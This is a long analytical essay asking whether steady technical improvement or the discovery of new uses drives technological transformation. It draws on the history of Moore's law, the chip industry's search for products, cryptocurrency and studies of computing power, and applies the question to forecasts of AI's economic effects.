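# Do new uses or steady technical improvement drive technological change? The argument from Moore's law and cryptocurrency, applied to AI

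## The argument and the terms it needs

People who forecast a technology's economic effects often measure how fast it is getting better or cheaper, extend the trend, and infer the effects from it. Critics reply that past technologies changed societies only when somebody found new uses for them, and that nobody could have predicted those uses from the trend. The disagreement is much older than today's artificial intelligence (AI), but AI has intensified it because AI is improving unusually fast and people differ widely over what the effects will be.

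Suppose engineers double the number of transistors (the microscopic switches that do the work) on a computer chip without raising its price. By the industry's usual measure, the chip is twice as good, but nobody is better off until somebody builds a product that needs the extra transistors. It may not be obvious what that product is. Gordon Moore, a founder of Intel, was unsure in *Are We Really Ready for VLSI2?* (1979) what the industry would do with a million transistors on a chip. Someone who thinks steady improvement drives change can reply that no designer could have made a smartphone from the chips of 1979, and that once chips were good enough, some kind of smartphone was only a matter of time.

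### Terms

The *underlying technology* is the general capability that people build on, such as the chip. An *application*, or use, is a product or practice that applies this capability to a particular purpose, such as a spreadsheet program that uses a chip to do a company's accounts. Some things are both. The World Wide Web is an application of the internet and the underlying technology of an online shop.

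*Steady scaling* means that the underlying technology improves regularly along a measurable trend, which usually takes growing investment to sustain. The standard example is Moore's 1965 projection. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew a line through five points for the number of components on a chip and extended it ten years, to 65,000 components in 1975. The line implied a doubling every year, or roughly a thousandfold rise in a decade.

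*Diffusion* is the spread of an application through firms, households and institutions. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (Knight First Amendment Institute), distinguishes it from adoption, which is one person's or firm's decision to use a technology. The Web diffused fast. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, 2026) describes its writer's surprise when a standard known only to specialists quickly became something everybody had heard of.

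*Transformation* is a large change in how an economy or society works, as distinct from a technical advance or a rise in investment. The car transformed the United States when suburbs, highways and road freight grew up around it, decades after the first engines ran.

Economists call something a *general-purpose technology* if many sectors use it, it keeps improving, and it makes innovation in those sectors more productive. Electricity is an example. It lit houses, drove factory machines and carried telegrams, and engineers in each of those trades could then invent things that had been impossible. A *killer application* is a use people want so much that they buy the underlying technology to get it. VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program for personal computers, came out in 1979 and for a year ran only on the Apple II. People paid about $100 for the program and at least $2,000 for a machine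 to run it.

### The argument in five steps

Nobody owns the argument. Put together from the people who have made parts of it, it runs like this:

1. Computing improved steadily, but transformation came with new uses.
2. Nobody could read those uses off the improvement trend.
3. A technology can improve and attract money for years without finding transformative uses, as cryptocurrency did.
4. AI is like these cases in the relevant respect.
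5. So a forecast of AI capability is not a forecast of transformation.

Cryptocurrency is digital money, such as Bitcoin. Many computers jointly keep the ledger of who owns it, called a *blockchain*, with no bank or company in charge.

Step 2 denies that uses turn up at known points along the trend. Without it, a forecaster could accept step 1 and still date new uses well enough from the trend. Cryptocurrency is the counterexample to a weaker claim the forecaster could then make, that uses always turn up eventually, even if nobody can say what they will be. Step 4 applies these points to AI. The "relevant respect" is that AI's large effects depend on uses that people have yet to find and that tests of AI ability do not reveal.

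Much of the evidence for step 2 comes from the economist Nathan Rosenberg's 1996 paper *Uncertainty and Technological Change*. Guglielmo Marconi, who invented the radio, expected steamship companies, newspapers and navies to use it for private messages between two points, and did not think of broadcasting. When others proposed broadcasting, a future leader of the industry could think of only one regular use for it, Sunday sermons. Patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the telephone company's research arm, at first refused to patent the laser because light had never mattered to communications. Lasers and glass fibre later transformed the long-distance telephone network. When Bell Labs announced the transistor in the late 1940s, the *New York Times* ran a small item on an inside page suggesting that it might improve hearing aids.

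Rosenberg admits that these are anecdotes. He also considered only technologies that turned out to matter economically. The anecdotes show that people failed to foresee the uses of successful technologies, but not how often a technology improves for years and never finds an important use. Step 3 therefore depends more on cryptocurrency than a long list of famous inventions might suggest.

The economist Brad DeLong (2026), in *Reacting to Matt Yglesias's Confession that A.I. Progress Is Giving Him Writer’s Block*, compares AI with Bitcoin directly. He writes that Bitcoin is still around, but nobody regards it as transformative or sees a serious use for it beyond a store of value and a bet on its price. He finds the same mood around AI, and sees no evidence that either technology is rapidly overturning society. But he grants that AI will have more of an impact, and that the balance between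 grifters and real technologists looking for uses is very different. Step 4 looks like the weakest of the five steps, both because of these differences and because a shared mood among enthusiasts is thin support for the claim that two technologies are alike in the way that matters.

### Three readings of the claim about uses

Step 1 is loose enough to cover claims of very different strength. The weakest is that improvement is not enough by itself, because a better chip changes nothing without uses. A stronger claim is that the timing of transformation depends more on new uses than on the pace of improvement. The strongest is that improvement hardly matters, so a forecaster could ignore the trend.

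The mildest claim, that improvement is not enough, does not imply the boldest, that improvement hardly matters. In a toy model, a technology's effect on the economy equals its quality multiplied by the value of the uses people have found for it. If they have found none, the effect stays at zero however much the quality improves, so improvement is not enough. But once there are some uses, doubling the quality doubles the effect, so improvement matters a great deal. A case of idle technology is therefore not evidence that improvement hardly matters. Showing that would require important uses that would have worked about as well on far worse technology.

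The early computer suggests the opposite. Thomas Watson, the president of IBM, rejected the idea of a large market for computers around 1949, and people have laughed at him since. Rosenberg thinks he was not necessarily far wrong about the machines of the day. ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, was more than 100 feet long and depended on 18,000 vacuum tubes working at once. Watson and his contemporaries did not foresee how much smaller, cheaper, faster and more reliable computers would become, or what people would then want them for. A machine like ENIAC could not have supported most of the later uses, even if someone had thought of them.

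Supersonic flight perhaps comes closest to supporting the boldest claim. In *When will language models be good enough?*, the machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel recounts the story that Boeing treated its 747 as a sideline while it put its main effort into a supersonic airliner. Some sixty years later, most airliners still resemble the 747. Halving the time of an Atlantic crossing was not worth the extra cost and noise, and Raffel wonders whether language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, will reach a similar point. They might, but aircraft had to improve enormously before anyone could turn down a faster one, and experts underrated that improvement too. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences judged the gas turbine impractical for aircraft because it would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower. Within a year, by Rosenberg's account, the British were running one that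 weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower. Supersonic flight supports only the claim that past some point extra performance may not be worth its price. Better performance also cost more in aircraft, whereas chips became better and cheaper at the same time.

The claim about timing needs a different kind of evidence, namely a technology that was good enough for a while before its big use arrived. The Web comes close. Second Thoughts explains that it spread quickly because computers were already common in homes and offices, and many already had modems or network connections for e-mail and online services such as AOL. The Web was a new use that drew on years of earlier improvement. This fits the claim that uses set the timing, but it fits equally well the view that the Web could spread fast only because the hardware had come first, so the example does little to show which view is right.

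### Who makes the argument

Eric Newcomer, a journalist who covers venture capital, expressed the argument as a worry. On the podcast Sourcery in 2024, he hoped that AI would not "go the way of blockchain", where companies build a lot of infrastructure and then "the application layer never really establishes use cases". The venture capital firm USV's *The Myth of The Infrastructure Phase* had described the same danger for blockchains in 2018. The episode's page, Sourcery's *Are LLMs Hitting a Wall?* (2024), lists a segment on overinvestment in infrastructure without applications, but it also reports that Newcomer pointed to applications already emerging in music, coding and customer support.

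In *AI is in a bubble, so was the Internet*, Matthew Harris quotes Newcomer's remark and replies that the internet was also in a bubble, yet it changed the world over about thirty years. He thought AI still needed agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) accurate enough to rely on, products with a working memory, and a way around shortages of data and energy. All of these require technical progress. Newcomer feared that the technology would arrive without the uses, while Harris more or less took the uses for granted and doubted that the technology was ready.

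The economist Arnold Kling gives a more specific version in *Is AI Progress Stalling?*, a mid-2026 essay. Kling ran a commercial website from 1994 to 1999. He recalls that new tools let websites do new things every few months, and that many webmasters and developers used them to build services that attracted the public. App developers later did the same for smartphones. With AI, he sees laboratories building the core technology and end users experimenting with it, but few people in between who make applications. He calls this "a missing layer" and suggests two causes: such developers may have no way to earn money, and they may fear that the laboratories will copy anything that succeeds. He worries that AI is falling behind the path the Web took in the late 1990s.

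Kling admits that his argument rests on little evidence. His main evidence is that he does nothing with AI that he could not have done two years earlier, and he acknowledges that in his seventies he may have less imagination and stamina for AI than he had for the Web. A lawyer among his readers replied that a "game changer" had come along about every six months and had made the old way of drafting court papers obsolete. The reasoning also has a gap. If one general product from a laboratory can serve the lawyer directly, the middle layer may be missing because fewer people need it.

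Chris Dixon, who runs the cryptocurrency arm of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gives technical improvement a larger role. *AI, Crypto, and Building the Next Internet with a16z’s Chris Dixon* (George and Dixon, 2025) discusses his view that technologies arrive in pairs or triples that reinforce one another. In his example, mobile phones took computing from hundreds of millions of people to billions, social networking was the killer application that attracted them, and cloud computing (renting computers over the internet) was the infrastructure that made it possible. People argued at the time over which of the three was the best bet, but he says each needed the others.

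Dixon also thinks that new technologies go through an imitative phase before a "native" one. In the 1990s businesses put their catalogues and magazines online. Social networking, which he regards as a new behaviour with no offline equivalent, took off only in the following decade. Getting from the Mosaic browser of 1993 to YouTube and Facebook took about twelve years. For AI, he thinks the imitative phase, in which a chatbot replaces a person in a call centre, could last twenty years. He still expects that phase to affect tens of millions of jobs.

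None of these three says that improvement hardly matters, and they don't agree about cryptocurrency. Dixon, whose firm invests in cryptocurrency, names it, AI and new devices as the next three technologies to reinforce one another, so he would reject step 3 as it stands. Harris, too, calls blockchain a technology in its infancy.

### The case for trusting the trend

Defenders of the trend can accept that uses matter. They claim that enough improvement makes uses cheap and obvious, so the trend is a forecaster's best guide. In many cases, the use is already known. Plenty of people would like a translator, a tutor or a programmer on call but go without because of the price. For these uses, the technology only has to become good and cheap enough, and a trend can help estimate when it will.

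In *Three Observations*, an essay of February 2025, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, writes that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months, and that lower prices lead to much more use. He compares this with Moore's law, which he takes as a doubling every eighteen months. Over three years, Moore's law gives a fourfold improvement, while AI prices fall by a factor of a thousand. If a fourfold improvement every three years was enough to put chips into cars, toys and televisions, a far faster trend should spread AI through most of the economy, as Altman expects, though he adds that life will go on mostly the same in the short run. Investors at a16z, Dixon's firm, also find a tenfold yearly fall in price for equal performance, and expect new uses to emerge as prices drop. Both Altman and a16z have a financial stake in the outcome. Their claim about falling prices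 is solid, but "more use" is more ambiguous, because it can mean new applications or simply more of the old ones.

A defender of the trend can accept all the failures of foresight that Rosenberg collected, because the arrival of some important use can be close to certain even when particular uses are unpredictable. If 5,000 people tinker with a technology independently, and each has one chance in a thousand of hitting on an important application, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^5000, which is more than 99%. Nobody can say in advance who will succeed, or with what. Falling prices also bring in more people to try. The weakest part of this argument is the assumed chance of one in a thousand. Cryptocurrency had plenty of tinkerers too, and having more people try does not help much if the chance per attempt is close to zero or if everybody is trying the same few ideas.

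The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel goes further in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, calling slow diffusion an excuse for missing capabilities. Firms hire skilled people all the time, he argues, and an AI that matched a skilled person would be easier to bring in. It could read a company's messages and documents in minutes, and the firm could copy an AI that had already worked well instead of risking a bad hire. He concludes that if firms were not using AI widely, it was because the AI was not yet good enough, not because they lacked ideas for using it.

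This is a strong reply to Kling and Newcomer, but it does not justify extending every trend. Patel also observed that models were growing more impressive at the pace expected by people who thought human-level AI was near, but more useful only at the pace the doubters expected. If he was right, by the end of 2025 test scores were no longer a good guide to usefulness, and a forecaster who extended them would have overestimated the effects. This is close to the conclusion in step 5, though the reasoning is different. Patel blamed abilities that the models lacked, above all learning on the job as a new employee does, whereas Kling blames a lack of people building applications. Kling's two years without anything new to do with the models fit either explanation. But if the models got better and nobody invented new uses for them, Patel would expect use to spread through firms quickly, while Kling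 would still expect to wait for that.

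## What Moore's law measured, and who found uses for the chips

The argument's first step is that computing improved steadily while transformation came with new uses, and its main example is Moore's law. But people use that name for trends in the number of components on a chip, the speed of a chip, the power of a whole computer, and the price of computing. These trends moved at different rates, and buyers had little reason to care about the number of components.

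### From counting components to measuring power

Moore's original claim was about manufacturing costs. A simple chip cost nearly the same to make and package however many components it carried, so adding components lowered the cost per component. Past a certain point, though, so many chips came out faulty that this cost rose again. In an invented example where each chip costs a dollar to make, a component costs 10 cents if each chip has 10 components and every chip works. It costs 2.5 cents with 50 components and 80% of the chips working, and 5 cents with 200 components and only 10% working.

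In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) wrote that the cost per component was lowest in circuits with 50 components, and that this number had roughly doubled every year. He expected it to reach 1,000 by 1970, when each component would cost a tenth as much, and 65,000 by 1975. The doubling applied only to this number; Moore also expected computers to become more powerful and cheaper, but he gave no rate for either. His forecast for 1970 included a condition about demand, that makers could produce such circuits "in moderate quantities".

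Ten years later, in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) revised the rate. He split the growth in components per chip since 1959 into its causes. The largest chips had grown about 20 times in area, and finer lines fit about 32 times as many components into the same space, a 640-fold increase in all. Yearly doubling required an increase of about 65,000-fold. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to clever design, which had reduced wasted space on the chips. Since little wasted space was left, he expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade.

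The 1975 paper also changed what the law measured, as the technology researcher Ilkka Tuomi (2002) pointed out in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*. Moore was now plotting the most complex chips available instead of those with the lowest cost per component. His chip for 1975 was a 16,384-bit memory device, which Tuomi doubts had anything like 65,000 components. Intel stopped making it within months. By comparison, the Intel 8080, the processor that started the personal computer, had 4,500 transistors. In *Moore's Law at 40*, Moore (2006) admitted that this type of memory had been a disaster, because stray radiation from the packaging wiped out bits. He had counted on it to keep the yearly doubling going for a few more years, and growth slowed at once without it.

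In The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*, Moore attributes the well-known figure of 18 months to Dave House, a colleague at Intel. House reasoned that the number of components doubled every two years while the transistors also got faster, so performance would double every 18 months. "I never said 18 months," Moore said in the Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s foundation stone* (2015). Other writers then applied House's figure to the power of whole computers, and finally to the price of computing. Over a decade, doubling every year gives a factor of about 1,000, doubling every 18 months about 100, and doubling every two years 32. Sam Altman used the 18-month version when he compared the fall in AI prices with Moore's law.

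Each extension of Moore's law beyond the number of components on a chip added an assumption. A computer's performance also depends on its memory, disks and software, and more demanding software can offset the gains from a faster chip. Tuomi quotes Moore's complaint that many tasks took longer on his 196-megahertz machine with Windows 95 than they had on a 60-megahertz machine with Windows 3.1. The link between components and speed has also weakened. Until about 2006, engineers could run transistors faster as they shrank them without using more power per unit of area. After that, according to The Chip Letter, performance grew more slowly although the number of components kept rising.

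### The uses Moore foresaw

Step 2 of the argument is that nobody could have predicted the new uses from the trend. Moore's 1965 article counts against that claim, because he used the trend to predict some of them. He predicted home computers, "or at least terminals connected to a central computer", automatic controls for cars, and portable communications equipment for individuals. He thought that an electronic wristwatch needed only a display. Most of these are now among the chip's most important consumer products.

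Moore was less successful at ranking them. He saw the biggest potential in large systems, such as telephone exchanges, and suggested that chips might revolutionise radar. He gave no dates for the home computer or the portable communicator, and said nothing about what people would do with them. A reader of the article in 1965 could have guessed that families would one day own computers, but would have found no hint of spreadsheets, video games or online shops. Step 2 therefore needs to be narrower. An expert could foresee kinds of device from the trend, but not which would matter most, when they would arrive, or what people would use them for.

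A company that understood the device did not necessarily know how to make a product that people wanted, either. In 1974 or 1975 Intel spent $15 million on a watch that was also supposed to work as a computer and predict the weather. Moore told eWeek decades later that "we weren't very good at the watch business."

Some forecasts from 1964 allow a more direct comparison between predicting a technology and predicting its use. Moore recalls a panel at which three executives looked about ten years ahead. Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments expected the industry to make 750 million logic gates (small circuits that each perform one logical operation) a year. Harry Knowles of Westinghouse expected 250,000 gates on a single wafer, the disc of silicon that makers cut into chips. Lester Hogan of Motorola expected a finished wafer to cost $10. Together, the forecasts imply that 3,000 wafers, costing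 $30,000 in total, would supply the whole world for a year.

Moore had thought Haggerty perceptive and Knowles ridiculous, but the industry achieved what Knowles predicted. Hogan's prediction was also close, after adjusting for inflation and larger wafers. Haggerty was badly wrong because the world used vastly more gates than he expected. This is only one panel, recalled forty years later, and the retelling may have sharpened the contrast. Still, it fits the idea that engineers can forecast a technology better than the demand for it. It is also a warning to sceptics, since someone who trusted the technical trend and assumed that buyers would appear would have done better than Haggerty.

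### Chips without products

Within a few years of the 1965 article, chip makers found that they could build more complex chips than they could sell. Moore's graph of the most complex chips on the market has a gap between 1965 and 1968. In the 1979 paper where he wondered what to do with a million transistors, Moore attributed the gap to a crisis of "product definition". Engineers were working hard in those years but could think of hardly any products that came near the limit of what they could make.

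They faced two obstacles when they divided a computer into complex blocks. Each block needed more connecting wires than any package of the time could hold. Each block was also different, so a factory would have had to make many types of chip in small numbers. Moore remembered discussing how to design and test several hundred new types every week, with perhaps 10 to 100 chips of each.

Calculators and memory ended the crisis for the chip makers. A calculator was simple enough to fit into about four 40-pin packages, and it sold in large numbers. Memory was even better suited, because every computer needs it and one design can serve them all. The industry found other markets and, in Moore's words, "simply circumvented" the original problem of dividing up a large computer, leaving the makers of large computers to cope by themselves.

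The microprocessor, which grew out of Intel's work on calculators, made many more uses possible. Because it is programmable, one design can control a cash register or run a word processor, and the chip maker does not have to know which. Tuomi remarks that the semiconductor industry solved its biggest problem, finding uses for its chips, by passing it to others. Software writers and equipment makers now had to find those uses, and they bore most of the cost.

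By 1979 Moore thought the old problem was coming back. Intel could have made devices two or three times as complex as its current processors, but somebody first had to define what those devices would be. Most of its new products were well below the complexity it could manufacture. Rising design costs made the problem worse. The effort needed to design the most complex chips was doubling every two and two-thirds years, and with inflation the cost doubled every two, while the manufacturing cost per chip stayed roughly the same. A design that costs a million dollars adds $10,000 to the price of each chip if the maker sells a hundred, and one dollar if it sells a million. Complex chips therefore needed mass markets, and apart from memory Moore could not say what those would be.

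This is good evidence for the mildest reading of step 1, that improvement is not enough by itself. It also gives some support to the claim that uses set the timing, since for about three years the industry had a capability it could not find products for. But three years is a short wait, and the delay was partly technical, because engineers lacked software to automate design and packages with enough connections. With better software and packages, they might have sold complex chips sooner to the customers they already had.

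Demand could also fall short of forecasts after a market had appeared. Intel introduced its 80286 microprocessor in 1982, and Moore recalled that sales volumes really began to grow in 1983. During that year's boom, customers told Intel they would need three times as much as it thought it could make. Intel licensed the design to other manufacturers, and the whole industry built factories as fast as it could. Demand turned out to be about a third of what customers had predicted. Tuomi, drawing on Moore's recollections, reports that prices collapsed in late 1984 and 1985, and that Intel shed a third of its workforce and closed about a dozen factories.

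Intel also gave up the kind of memory chip in which it had led the technology for 15 years. It had a leading one-megabit chip ready, but needed to spend $400 million on new factories to make it in volume. Nobody in the business was making money, and Moore called the decision not to invest "very easy".

The bust shows how hard demand is to forecast. Haggerty's estimate had been far too low, and these customers' forecasts of their own purchases, made only a year or two ahead, were too high by a factor of three. People kept buying chips, though far fewer than forecast, so the bust does not show that they had no use for them. Moore's later charts even suggest that it barely affected the underlying trend. The industry's revenue rises and falls over the years, while the number of transistors it shipped climbs without visible bumps.

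### Tuomi's attack on the law

Tuomi's essay argues that the popular versions of Moore's law were never true. It also argues that the chip industry's growth depended on a stream of inventions made outside the industry.

The most relevant evidence on the first claim is about prices, because the price version of Moore's law is the one people use to forecast economic effects. Price changes are difficult to measure because computers improved enormously. The median price of a desktop computer in the United States roughly doubled between 1976 and 1990, and by 1999 it was back near its 1978 level, but buyers were getting a much better machine. Economists adjust for this by estimating what buyers pay for each feature. If a 100-megahertz machine costs $500 more than an otherwise identical 60-megahertz one, and next year the faster machine sells at the slower one's old price, they count that as a $500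 fall.

Tuomi cites one set of estimates, by the economist Ernst Berndt and colleagues, in which quality-adjusted desktop prices fell by 18% a year from 1976 to 1989, 34% a year from 1989 to 1994, and 41% a year from 1994 to 1999. Tuomi converts these rates into halving times of about 50, 28 and 24 months, and concludes that the price of computing never halved every 18 months.

Those halving times are wrong because they come from the formula for something that grows by 18, 34 or 41% a year. A price that falls by the same percentage halves sooner. For example, a price that falls by 41% a year is at 59% of its starting level after one year and 35% after two, so it halves well before the end of the second year. The correct formula divides the logarithm of 0.5 by the logarithm of the fraction of the price that remains after a year.

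| Period | Yearly fall in price | Halving time given by Tuomi | Correct halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–1989 | 18% | about 50 months | about 42 months |
| 1989–1994 | 34% | about 28 months | about 20 months |
| 1994–1999 | 41% | about 24 months | about 16 months |

In the late 1990s, prices on this measure fell slightly faster than they would under the popular version of the law. But Tuomi also reports an estimate by another economist, Ariel Pakes, that personal computer prices fell by only about 17% a year from 1995 to 2000. At that rate, prices halve in about 45 months, nearly three times as long as on the first measure for almost the same years. Because two careful methods give such different results, nobody can say with confidence whether the 18-month rule held.

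The futurist Ray Kurzweil replied to Tuomi in 2003 in defence of exponential growth, and Tuomi's own figures give him considerable support. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971, and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000. The number therefore doubled about every 24.5 months, almost exactly the rate Moore suggested in 1975. Tuomi is right that the path was uneven. The doubling time was about 22 months in the first decade, then about 33, then about 54 across several generations of Pentium, until designers moved large amounts of memory onto the processor chip and the count rose sharply. He is also right that the 18-month rule doesn't fit transistors, since it would have put nearly 1.5 billion of them on a chip by 2000. But a trend this uneven can still be useful to someone planning decades ahead. The first claim holds insofar as the popular law was several laws, some of them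 poorly measured, but Tuomi's verdict that it "never was valid" goes too far.

The second claim matters more for the argument about uses. Tuomi describes an industry that repeatedly ran short of customers until a new product revived demand. The first such products were digital clocks and calculators, followed by minicomputers and mainframes. The IBM PC and Microsoft's software revived demand in the mid-1980s, when nobody in the industry seemed able to make a profit, and the Web did so in the mid-1990s. Chip makers kept supplying more transistors without knowing who wanted them, and inventors elsewhere kept finding uses for them.

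This history is persuasive, though "outside" is a slight exaggeration, since Intel itself developed both the microprocessor and much of the early market for memory chips. But it doesn't fully explain the causes, because each rescue needed chips that had only recently become good and cheap enough. Nobody could have sold a PC to a small business at 1965 prices. Tuomi grants that the industry's aggressive pricing helped chips spread, but he still attributes the high demand mainly to inventions made elsewhere.

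The improvement did not follow automatically from physics either. Moore recalls that chip makers used to bring in a new generation of manufacturing technology every three years. Once they recognised the pattern, they moved to every two years to get ahead of their competitors, so knowing about the trend sped it up. This seems to show that Moore's law drove the industry, at least for a while, although Tuomi denies that it did. But the trend can last only as long as sales grow to match the cost of a chip factory, which doubles every four years according to a rule cited in The Chip Letter.

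### How much a better chip is worth

Tuomi's essay discusses the economist Robert Gordon's suggestion that computer prices fell so fast because the usefulness of additional computing fell fast too. Customers who already had enough computing power would not buy more unless the industry offered them much more at a much lower price. By 2000, for example, Gordon had a computer with a hundred times the memory and sixty times the speed of his first one, from 1983, but he could not type or think any faster.

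Gordon's argument is about the last unit of computing people buy. They keep buying until one more unit is worth no more than its price, so if the price has fallen by 99%, the last unit is worth very little. The earlier units may still be worth a great deal. Water is cheap for the same reason, even though it is useful. We also can't tell from a falling price why it fell, since better manufacturing would have made chips cheaper even if demand had been growing. The argument is therefore a strong objection to valuing computing by multiplying the number of transistors by a fixed amount, but it does little to refute the view that computing as a whole changed a great deal.

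In 1999 Theo Claasen, the head of technology at Philips Semiconductors, proposed that usefulness grows as the logarithm of technology, a relationship known as Claasen's law. Going from 1 unit of computing power to 10 would then add as much usefulness as going from 10 to 100. If computing power doubles every two years, it grows tenfold about every 6.6 years, and usefulness rises by the same amount in each of those periods. Exponential growth in computing power would therefore produce linear growth in usefulness.

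Elektor's *How can a society survive twenty-five years of exponential technology growth?* uses this idea to explain why people cope so easily with rapid change. A horse cart covers thirty kilometres in a day, an early car in an hour and a supersonic aircraft in a minute. Transport took centuries to become roughly a thousand times faster, while electronics improved that much in ten to fifteen years. People still coped because the change they noticed was linear.

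Claasen's law is only a rule of thumb. It doesn't determine how many times more useful one machine is than another, because that ratio depends on the unit of measurement. With logarithms to base 2, doubling a computer's memory from 128 to 256 megabytes raises its usefulness from 7 to 8, a gain of one-seventh. If memory is measured in kilobytes, the same change raises usefulness from 17 to 18, a gain of one-seventeenth. The only part of the law that doesn't depend on the unit is that each doubling adds the same amount of usefulness.

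That seems plausible for a single use, such as word processing. It works less well when a use requires a minimum level of performance. A computer too slow to play video is useless for watching films, while a slightly faster one may be good enough. New uses produce jumps in usefulness like this, which a smooth curve leaves out. The price measures that Tuomi examined leave them out too. They include improvements in processor speed, but not how much more valuable a computer became once its owner could connect it to the internet.

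Bell's law is an attempt to describe the jumps. Gordon Bell, an American computer designer, proposed in 1972 that roughly every decade, cheaper components make possible a new and less expensive class of computer, which brings its own software, new uses and a new industry. Minicomputers, personal computers and smartphones all fit fairly well. If this is right, a forecaster can use the trend to estimate when the next class will be affordable, which is more than step 2 seems to allow. But this is still less than a forecast of economic effects, because the law doesn't predict what people will do with the new machines.

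### Five fields where computing power paid off

The best evidence that better chips produced better results comes from Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. They collected records from five fields of how much computing power people had used and how good the results were. They then fitted a line to performance against the logarithm of computing power for each field.

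| Field | Data points | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 rating points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 rating points | 49% |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | 22 | error smaller by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points on a 100-point accuracy score | 87% |
| Offshore oil exploration by BP | 33 | success rate higher by 43 percentage points | 85% |

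A chess player rated 242 points above an opponent can expect to take about 80% of the points in a match. The weather forecasts come from NOAA, a US government agency. For forecasts up to seven days ahead, the gain was about the same, and computing power explained at least 73% of the variation.

These gains required enormous increases in computing power. NOAA's average error for three-day forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. At the growth rate Thompson and colleagues estimate, NOAA's computing power must have increased more than a hundred-million-fold over those 45 years. In all five fields, doubling the computing power improved performance by only about 1 to 8%. Progress looked steady because computing power grew by between 38% a year in chess and 145% a year in protein folding. This relationship between computing power and performance is close to Claasen's law, but with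 measured performance in place of perceived usefulness, and it has the same general shape as the scaling laws AI researchers have found for their models.

The percentages in the last column may overstate the effect of computing power. Software also improved over those decades, and a line fitted to computing power alone includes the effect of anything that rose alongside it. Thompson and colleagues describe an experiment which found that a modern chess program running on an ordinary personal computer of 1994 would have played at world champion Garry Kasparov's level. IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue, which first beat him in 1996, had vastly more computing power, so better software could have substituted for much of the hardware. In Go, a new search method greatly improved the programs after it appeared in 2006, which may be one reason why computing power explains only half of the variation there.

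To show that the extra computing caused the gains, the study relies more on tests within the fields than on statistics. For example, before asking for money for a faster machine, NOAA can let a forecast that normally runs for one hour run for two and see how much it improves. The engineers who built Deep Blue expected about 200 rating points from each tenfold increase in speed, close to the 242 in the historical data. This evidence is convincing for chess and weather. The evidence on protein folding is much thinner, with five data points, and the oil result comes from a single company. The researchers had meant to study four companies, but two had too few data points and they did not trust the data from the third.

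The oil result also shows that technology can have to improve just to keep performance from falling. By the study's estimates, BP's success rate would have fallen by 14 percentage points a year if its computing power had stayed the same, because the easy wells were running out. Its computing power grew by about 70% a year, which offset roughly 10 of those points.

These results rule out the strongest version of step 1, that improvement hardly matters. They are weaker evidence about where uses come from, because in all five fields people knew what they wanted before they had the computing power to get it. Oil exploration is the clearest case. Geophysicists knew in the late 1970s how to map rock in three dimensions from the echoes of shock waves, but the calculations were too expensive. By 1982 computing had become cheap enough. A well drilled with the method has about a 70% chance of success,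 compared with 30 to 35% without it. A forecaster who followed the price of computing could have estimated when this use would arrive, contrary to the claim in step 2 that nobody can.

Spending on chess machines rose until Deep Blue's matches against Kasparov in 1996 and 1997, and then fell. Programs kept getting stronger, but on cheaper computers. Once a machine had beaten the world champion, hardly anyone would pay for a supercomputer to play chess, however many rating points another tenfold increase in computing power would have added.

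## How better technology and new uses depend on each other

The inventions that kept rescuing the chip industry needed chips that had only recently become good enough. If better chips and new uses each make the other more valuable, there is no fixed amount of credit to divide between them, though people who argue over which one drove computing tend to assume there is.

### Dividing the credit

In the toy model, a technology's value is its quality times its uses. If both start at 1, value is also 1. Raising quality tenfold without finding new uses brings value to 10, a gain of 9. Finding ten times as many uses for the old technology also adds 9. Doing both brings value to 100, a gain of 99. The separate gains add up to only 18, so the other 81 comes from raising quality and uses together. The model gives no basis for dividing that 81 between the engineers and the people who invented the uses.

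The order of events can make either better quality or new uses look like the main driver. Suppose each multiplies value by ten. If quality rises first, value goes from 1 to 10, and new uses then raise it to 100, so the uses seem to account for 90 of the 99 points gained. If the uses come first, quality seems to account for the 90. In the late 1960s chip makers could build more than they had products for, so a historian who describes those years in order will tend to credit the products.

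Quality and uses each rose tenfold, so each contributed a factor of ten. These ratios are a fair description, but they don't show what would have happened to one without the other. The ratios would be the same whichever one influenced the other. If nobody would have looked for new uses without the better chips, quality caused part of the rise in uses. If chip makers improved their chips because they expected more customers, uses caused part of the rise in quality.

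We can still ask whether quality or uses were scarcer at a given time. With a quality of 100 and two uses, one more use adds 100 to their product, while one more unit of quality adds 2. With a quality of 2 and a hundred uses, these gains are reversed. So the claim that new uses determine when transformation happens can be true of a technology in one decade and false in the next.

### Why both sides invest too little

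The standard model of this relationship comes from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies* (1992). It has one maker of the general-purpose technology, such as a chip company, and many sectors that use it, such as the makers of cars, hearing aids and medical scanners. The chip company chooses the quality of its chip, *z*, and pays for the research needed to reach it. Each sector chooses how far to advance its own technology, *T*, and pays for that research. For a car maker, *T* might be how precisely the engine controls work.

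The central assumption is that a better chip makes the car maker's own research more profitable. In symbols, if π(*z*, *T*) is the car maker's return before research costs, then ∂²π/∂*z*∂*T* > 0. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call this an innovational complementarity. When the chip improves, the car maker does more research and develops better controls. These increase its demand for good chips, so the chip company gains more from improving them and does more research too. The process settles when neither side can gain by changing its plan while the other keeps to its own. It may settle at a low level, where the chip is too poor to have many uses and the chip company gains too little from those few uses to improve it.

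Even the best of these outcomes involves too little research, because no chip price gives both companies the full benefit of what they invest. If the chip company sells chips for what they cost to make, it earns nothing on its research. If it charges more, it reduces the car maker's return. This would be true even if the chip company were not a monopoly.

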